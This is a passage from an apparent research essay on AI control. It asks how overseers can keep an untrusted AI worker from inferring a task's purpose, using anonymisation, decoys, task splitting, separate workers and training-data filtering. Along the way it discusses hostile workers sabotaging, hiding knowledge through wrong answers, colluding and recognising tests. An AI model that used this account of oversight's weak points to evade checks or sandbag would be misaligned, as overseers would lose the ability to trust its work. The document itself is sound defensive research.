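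That agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. For people who have published a lot, a newer model's training data can take the place of stored records. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 interviews about real people's work, based on their public web pages, and removed the names. Three openly available models could identify 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web.

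Wen and Li also masked names of all kinds in a sample of previously identifiable interviews and gave models web access. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models attributed the resulting contradictions to transcription errors. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the name had already appeared in the model's search.

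In these interviews, people described their own jobs in about 800 words, which gave far more clues than most fragments do. The results of Pham and colleagues greatly overstate the risk of recognition for a worker that receives one short fragment and remembers no others. They apply much better to the company that runs the model, or to a worker that keeps notes.

### Sorting fragments by source

Even a worker that can't name anyone may be able to tell which fragments belong together. Pham and colleagues had their attacker sort the anonymous conversations into groups, one for each presumed author. For each conversation, they measured how much of its group came from the same user and how much of that user's output was in the group. They averaged each share over all conversations and combined the two averages into one score, which would be 0.5 if both were one half.

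The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on coding conversations and 0.4 to 0.5 on general chats. Trivial strategies, such as putting every conversation in its own group, scored 0.1 to 0.3. The best methods' groups still contained many errors, but a worker with many fragments could use such groups to decide which clues to combine. Pieces of one parent task share a subject, which might make them easier to group than one person's unrelated chats, but a careful split would make the pieces less alike.

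Clues accumulate quickly. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker tried to identify Reddit users from their comments. The attacker's first eight guesses included the right person 2% of the time when it had one comment by that user, and 93% of the time when it had sixteen.

### Removing detail

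An overseer can also remove whatever the worker doesn't need. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the least personal information users could reveal without getting a worse answer. They first removed as many personal details as they could from each request, then restored details step by step until a judging model rated the answer as good as the one to the original request.

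For GPT-5, Zhou and colleagues could delete 85.7% of the personal details in ordinary chat requests and make another 8.6% vaguer, for example by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S." For a very small model, they could delete only 19.3%. A capable worker needs less detail, presumably because it is better at filling in what is missing. Unfortunately for the overseer, the same ability should help it guess what the request is for. When asked directly which details to remove, models tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them.

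The details that make a text revealing sometimes also make it useful. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li and Li (2026) note that the context that identifies a person in interviews with real users also makes the text valuable for research. Their method masks such details, then writes substitutes that keep as much of the useful content as possible.

*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on 2,182 real requests. A small model on the user's side altered every sensitive detail it found. GPT-4.1 then answered the altered request and, separately, inferred from it the kind of profile an advertiser might keep. The privacy score measures how far this profile differs from the one inferred from the original request, and the quality score compares the answers to the two versions.

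| Change to each sensitive detail | Privacy | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete it | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Replace it with a similar false detail | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Make it vaguer | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Keep it and add a decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

(Quality is below 1 even for unchanged requests because the model's answers vary.)

Deleting details did worst on both measures, partly because the rest of the request often implies what is missing. In an example from Yang and colleagues, someone gives their age and town, mentions a recent diagnosis of depression and asks for a good therapist nearby. Without the age, the town and the word "depression", the message still reveals a mental-health problem because it asks for a therapist, and deleting that would mean losing the answer. Yang and colleagues also built a system that chose the best change for each detail. It still failed to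 protect the profile for 17.5% of requests, although it had altered details in every one of them.

### Decoys

A *decoy* is a false request that the overseer sends along with the real one. In the therapist example, Yang and colleagues' system also asks for a dentist, then discards that part of the answer. Its automatic filter recovered the right part 97.6% of the time.

The good privacy score is less reassuring for an overseer who distrusts the worker, because the real request is still there. One equally plausible decoy takes away a single bit of information. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusionPrompt*, give the general rule, which is another case of Bayes' rule:

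probability that a request is real = its prior / sum of the priors of all the requests sent

With 19 equally plausible decoys, the worker can give the real request a probability of only 5%. But if it considers the real request 100 times as plausible as each decoy, the probability is 100/119, or 84%. Decoys therefore have to convince a reader who knows which requests are common. Mai and colleagues found that two small models trained to pick out the real request did little better than chance when all the decoys were fluent, though a leading model might do better.

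Splitting a task greatly reduces the number of decoys needed. Suppose a request contains three sensitive details and the overseer wants to hide each among ten possibilities. Because a worker may already know two of the details, the overseer has to send every combination, or 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 versions. If the overseer can split the request into three questions with one detail each, 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 versions are enough. In experiments with ten possibilities per detail, splitting reduced the bill by a factor of 3.3 on average, and with fifty possibilities, by a factor of 18.2.

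With GPT-4o, the whole procedure lowered accuracy from 79% to 73% on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The loss probably came from splitting the questions and recombining the answers rather than from the decoys, since the model received every real sub-question unaltered.

A worker that saw all thirty questions might also notice that only three of them fit together. The overseer could avoid this by sending each set of ten to a different worker.

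Decoys can also test for a hostile worker if the overseer knows the right answers to them. A worker that can't tell which of twenty requests is real has to sabotage all of them, which the overseer will notice, or pick one, with a 5% chance that it's the real one. Sending twenty requests takes about twenty times as much work.

### Common fragments and separate workers

An overseer can try to send only fragments that could have come from many different parent tasks, as Christiano's condition requires, instead of surrounding a revealing fragment with decoys. Ma and colleagues tested a similar idea for hiding which texts share an author. Most rewriting tools treat each text separately, so a writing habit that survives in all of a user's texts still links them. Ma and colleagues generated several versions of each text and chose among them jointly, so that a user's texts resembled other people's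 more and one another less.

The best method Ma and colleagues tested protected a single text far better than a collection. With one Reddit post per user, the attacker's first eight guesses included the right person 2.9% of the time, close to the 3.2% expected by chance among 250 users. With sixteen blog posts per user, they included the right person 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% for two earlier rewriting methods. Choosing the rewritten versions jointly hardly affected their quality, and skipping that step made users easier to identify as the number of texts grew.

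That is a reason to give related pieces to different workers. People who hand out jobs online have the same problem when, for example, they need someone to type up confidential forms. A whole job may leak private information even if its individual pieces do not. *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks* (Celis, Reddy and colleagues, 2016) defines a measure of this leakage and shows how to assign the pieces to limit it. If the employer decides who gets which piece, the method leaks nothing by that measure. If workers choose their own pieces, some leakage is unavoidable but can be bounded.

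AI workers don't normally choose their jobs, so the more favourable case applies. An overseer can also reset a worker after each piece, as in Christiano's meta-execution. But the guarantee covers only the leaks the measure counts, and someone still has to recognise which pieces are revealing when combined.

Workers may also share what they have seen. In *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018) estimate from workers' answers how likely each pair is to be colluding, then divide the sensitive information among workers who probably aren't. Collusion would be harder to detect among copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes whether or not they communicate. Using models from different companies would make comparing their answers more informative and keep any one company from collecting all the pieces.

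### One subtask, rewritten three times

The following invented request comes from someone running a drug trial. An "adverse event" is anything harmful that happens to a patient during the trial, and warfarin is a blood thinner.

| Version | What the worker reads |
|---|---|
| Original | "Hi!! Patient 0417 in Leeds (61, arm B, takes warfarin) spent two nights in hospital with a nosebleed on day 9 of Corvexil. Serious adverse event or not? Need it for Friday's safety board. Ta, Tom" |
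| Placeholders and neutral style | "Patient [ID_1] in [PLACE_1] (61, arm B, takes warfarin) spent two nights in hospital with a nosebleed on day 9 of [DRUG_1]. Is this a serious adverse event? The safety board needs the answer by [DATE_1]." |
| Unneeded detail removed | "Does a two-night hospital stay for a nosebleed make an adverse event serious?" |
| Wording that many tasks share | "A case counts if it meets at least one of five conditions. The answers are no, no, yes, no, no. Does it count?" |

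The placeholders hide Tom, Leeds and the name of the drug. The worker can still infer that this is a drug trial and that a decision about patients' safety depends on the answer, which is most of what it would need for sabotage. But without the drug's name, it can't recall useful facts about the drug, including whether it is safe to take with warfarin.

With the unneeded detail gone, "adverse event" still suggests drug safety, but the question could come from a training course as easily as from a real trial, so the stakes are much less clear. The worker can still answer correctly, since the usual rules count an event as serious if it requires a hospital stay. But it can no longer warn anyone that the new drug and the blood thinner may together have caused the bleeding, which could matter more to the patients than how the trial classifies the event.

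The last version might come from an insurance claim, a tax form or a piece of software, so the worker can infer almost nothing about its purpose or stakes. The worker also can't tell if one of the five answers is wrong, and a one-line program could do its job. Whoever turned the patient's record into those five answers had to read the original, so the overseer now has to trust that person or model instead.

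## Training a worker that lacks the knowledge

A worker that has never seen the word "washout" in its medical sense can't use it to infer a task's purpose. An overseer could therefore leave the fragments unchanged and train a worker that can't interpret the clues in them. Whether this works depends on what the training data contain and how much a model can work out from them.

### A program that learns only from its inputs

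*Side-channels*, a short essay posted online in 2022, considers how ignorant a powerful AI could be. A *side channel* is an unintended route for information into or out of a computer, such as the time a calculation takes or the sound the machine makes. Security engineers usually assume that some side channels will always remain. The essay accepts this for information leaving a computer, because an eavesdropper can use clocks, microphones and magnetic sensors, but a program inside the computer has no such instruments. If the program is *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, and the computer runs it correctly, its surroundings can't affect what it computes, so it can learn about the outside only from its inputs. For an AI, these include its training data.

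The essay sets two conditions for an AI that couldn't learn any particular facts about human psychology, viruses or biochemistry. First, its training data must be just as likely in a universe where atoms work differently and silicon-based octopuses build AI. Second, it must run on error-correcting memory, without a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness.

Under the first condition, the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the random shift that disguised a logarithm, so even a perfect reasoner would learn nothing about the builders from the data.

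The essay's best example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. Its training data is only the rules and its own games, so it learns nothing about people, however well it plays. A simulator that throws randomly shaped objects around would produce more useful training data, but the data would be slightly riskier because it reveals some physics. Web text fails the first condition completely.

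Commenters objected that the hardware reveals information. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that adds up a long list could use such errors to infer how many processor cores shared the work. The essay's author replied that such binary numbers are natural enough for aliens to use too, and guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have one of the format's odder features, in which case that feature provides at most 3.3 bits about who built the machine. A commenter answered that the format involves many such choices, and a few bits from each add up.

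Another objection was that cosmic rays can flip bits in memory, which a program can detect. The author cited rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimates of 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That is 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults for the whole run. A run a thousand times as long would be expected to have 0.2 to 60, but random flips carry no useful information about life on Earth.

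The author was willing to "bet the farm" that a carefully run, task-specific AI could not learn any virology through side channels. One commenter was unconvinced, because writing to some memory chips very rapidly flips neighbouring bits, and a program might use this as a crude clock. That could make known attacks on processors possible again, though the commenter didn't claim that this particular attack would work.

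These leaks hardly matter for a worker that reads English, because a model trained on the web has already read the processor manuals and a great deal about the people who use the processors. An overseer who needs such a worker can only try to remove part of what it would otherwise learn.

### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered to exclude biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model first listed suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The strict version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training text. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second model to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

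The filtered models did worse on multiple-choice questions about the missing subject than a model trained on all the data. They did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

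This matters to an overseer who distrusts the worker, because a hostile model can hide knowledge by giving wrong answers. A little retraining will probably bring hidden knowledge back, so slow relearning is better evidence of real ignorance than wrong answers are.

A worker trained without certain knowledge can still use it when the input supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer only if they had a particular scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. Likewise, a worker without medical knowledge could recognise a drug trial if its fragment explained what "washout" means, or if it could look the word up. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, but it would also make a worker useless for any subtask on the subject. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with an abstract.

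O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, which an overseer might hope would lead a worker to infer the wrong purpose. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on real biology. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, and that thousands of unconnected falsehoods didn't form a coherent belief.

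In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data, the subject matter that would be relevant in the drug-trial example. They filtered individual tokens because revealing fragments often occur in otherwise irrelevant documents. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English text.

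Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed on medical text like an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power.

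However, these tests measure whether a model can answer questions about a subject, not whether it can recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. The filtered models must have been able to tell medical questions from others, perhaps because the words were unfamiliar. A worker trained on filtered data might therefore be unable to say what "washout" means but still recognise that the fragment concerns a subject its developers had filtered out.

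### Removing text about AI

To keep a worker from recognising tests and oversight, developers could leave writing about AI out of its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about AI in general and documents that portray intelligent machines as evil, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the main training text. The filter left some basic knowledge of AI in place.

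They wanted to know whether models behave badly because they have read that AIs behave badly. Each of their 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. Before any training as an assistant, the models chose the bad action this often:

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
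|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Everything, plus invented stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The invented stories made up only about 1% of the training text, and the researchers based them on the situations in the article questions. The textbook questions had no matching stories, so the improvement on them is better evidence that the training generalized.

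These results concern what a model chooses to do, and Tice and colleagues did not report whether the filtered models were worse at recognising a test or guessing who might check their answers. Removing benchmarks and papers about them from Opus 4.6's training data would presumably have made it harder for the model to identify BrowseComp from memory, but it could still have noticed that the question was strangely specific.

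The more effective treatment also makes a model less ignorant, because stories about AIs that resist temptation in high-stakes situations teach it what such situations look like. An overseer may have to choose between a worker that knows little about its situation and one that has read many good examples of how to behave in it.

Filtering works better on biology than on conduct, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness don't depend on precise knowledge. Knowledge of stakes seems closer to the second kind. A developer can delete the literature on drug trials, but novels, news reports and ordinary conversation still imply that a mistake in a hospital can kill someone.

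### Models that stop at a given year

Training a model only on text from before a cut-off date removes many subjects at once. Economists use such models to test forecasts without the risk that the training data includes the outcomes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several series of English-language models, including one with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024 and another with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

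A model whose training data stops in 1913 has never read about computers, AI benchmarks or atomic bombs. Drug trials with arms and washout periods became standard only decades later. The model also can't have read anything by the people who might oversee it today.

It is difficult to train a model that lacks knowledge of later events, because that knowledge gets into the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Possible sources include wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books.

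In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their own model, TypewriterLM, with talkie and others by asking each about 1,744 historical events. The lower figure in each range below counts only answers with the right year and correct further information, while the higher figure also accepts answers with a wrong year.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | School science questions | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
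|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 0–0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 4 billion | 77% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The science scores are for models before any training as assistants.)

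Leakage looks very low, but these models also recall few of the events their training data should cover. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score is weak evidence about its training data, because the model hardly recalls anything. Talkie, which recalls the most, also leaks the most, at up to nine of 1,025 later events. Better models trained on the same text might reveal more leaks.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that had started before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's records listed the year of the first volume, so the filter let later volumes through. An overseer who relies on labels to remove a subject could make a similar mistake.

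Training a model as an assistant can also give it modern knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires both the original training text and the later instructions to predate the cut-off. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers during this training, and an earlier version of talkie ended up writing in numbered lists like those on websites. Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common function words.

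All of this makes the models less capable. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie with the same amount of computing power but on modern web text. Talkie scored lower on average, and the gap shrank by only about half when they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. But talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic. Poorly scanned books explain some of the difference. In a separate experiment, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from the same text transcribed by people.

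Models like talkie can also learn a little about subjects that didn't exist before their cut-off. One of them wrote correct one-line programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing several examples. In one case, it turned an encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. As with the filtered biology models, the input supplied some of the missing knowledge.

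### Inferring a fact that no document states

Filters look for documents that state a fact or mention a subject, but a model may be able to infer the fact from documents that do neither.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with unnamed cities. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos labels such as "City 50337" and retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, each giving the approximate distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. The known city was always at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no example paired Paris with London.

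One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. If that is accurate to within 300 kilometres, the city lies in a ring around Sydney that covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so the example provides about 5.5 bits. A distance to a second city gives another ring, which usually crosses the first in two places, and a third distance normally settles which of the two is right. The examples never mention that Paris is at that spot, so the model had to know this from pretraining.

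Treutlein and colleagues then asked the retrained models what City 50337 was, without showing them any of the examples or letting them reason in writing. Across ten models and all five cities, the average rate of correct answers was 56%. The models could also use the information to answer related questions. When asked which food was common in an unnamed city, they gave 57% probability to the right dish against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

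The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 relevant examples into the input, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They had not optimised this version of the test, and a current model that can reason in writing would probably do much better.

Models could also combine much weaker clues. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers retrained models on single flips of one coin or the other, then asked them about its bias. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they assigned to possible answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

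The models struggled with complicated patterns, and in 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought existing models were unlikely to infer patterns this way in cases that mattered for safety. However, GPT-4 did consistently better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old. The training examples were also all about one narrow puzzle. In ordinary training data, the clues would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, though they would also be more varied.

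Later studies found related abilities. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* describes models that learned the layout of a simulated city from statements about which places were near each other, then planned routes between places that no statement had connected. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), after a model was retrained on the statement that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, it answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain what they see in later training.

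Models can also infer things about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues retrained models on examples of insecure code. The models could then report that the code they wrote was insecure. In another of their experiments, training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century. It presumably still knew about the modern world, so a model that behaves as if it lived in an earlier period doesn't necessarily lack later knowledge.

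This kind of inference is a particular problem for Christiano's method because each new model learns to imitate the previous group of workers. Even if an overseer resets every worker after each fragment, so that none sees more than one, a successor trained on thousands of those fragments could learn what the parent tasks had in common. None of these studies tested this. An overseer could reduce the risk by keeping fragments from sensitive projects out of the training data.

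### Subtasks for a narrow worker

A worker without the knowledge that would reveal a task's purpose is useful only if its subtask doesn't require that knowledge, which may be true of many subtasks. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes screening instruction data with a classifier for facts that could become outdated. Most examples in every data set passed, because instructions mostly concern the form of an answer, and maths and coding problems depend largely on logic.

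The invented drug trial includes subtasks of several kinds:

| Subtask | What the worker has to know | Worker that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Count the days between the end of washout and the first visit | English and the calendar | One trained without medical text |
| Decide whether a hospital stay makes an adverse event serious | The rule for serious events | The same, if the fragment states the rule |
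| Put the trial's report into plainer English | What the medical terms mean | One with medical knowledge |
| Notice that the new drug and warfarin may together have caused the bleeding | How the two drugs work | One with medical knowledge |

For the first job, a narrow language model is useful mainly when the dates are in untidy notes, since a short program could otherwise do the work. For the second job, stating the rule gives the worker a clue that the filter had removed, though the worker would still know less about the trial than a pharmacologist would. The last two jobs require the same knowledge that reveals the purpose.

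O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without sensitive knowledge and giving it access to a database of that knowledge only when it works for trusted users. An overseer could similarly give most fragments to narrow workers. For the few fragments that require more knowledge, the overseer could supply the missing facts or use a better-informed worker. Those few are likely to include the fragments where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

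The overseer also has to decide, before training begins, what to remove. A model trained without medical text might suit a drug trial but would still recognise an attack on a hospital's network. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, so training a separate one for every secret would be expensive. Training a leading model that way would cost far more. An overseer can instead rewrite a fragment in seconds, after learning what the project is.
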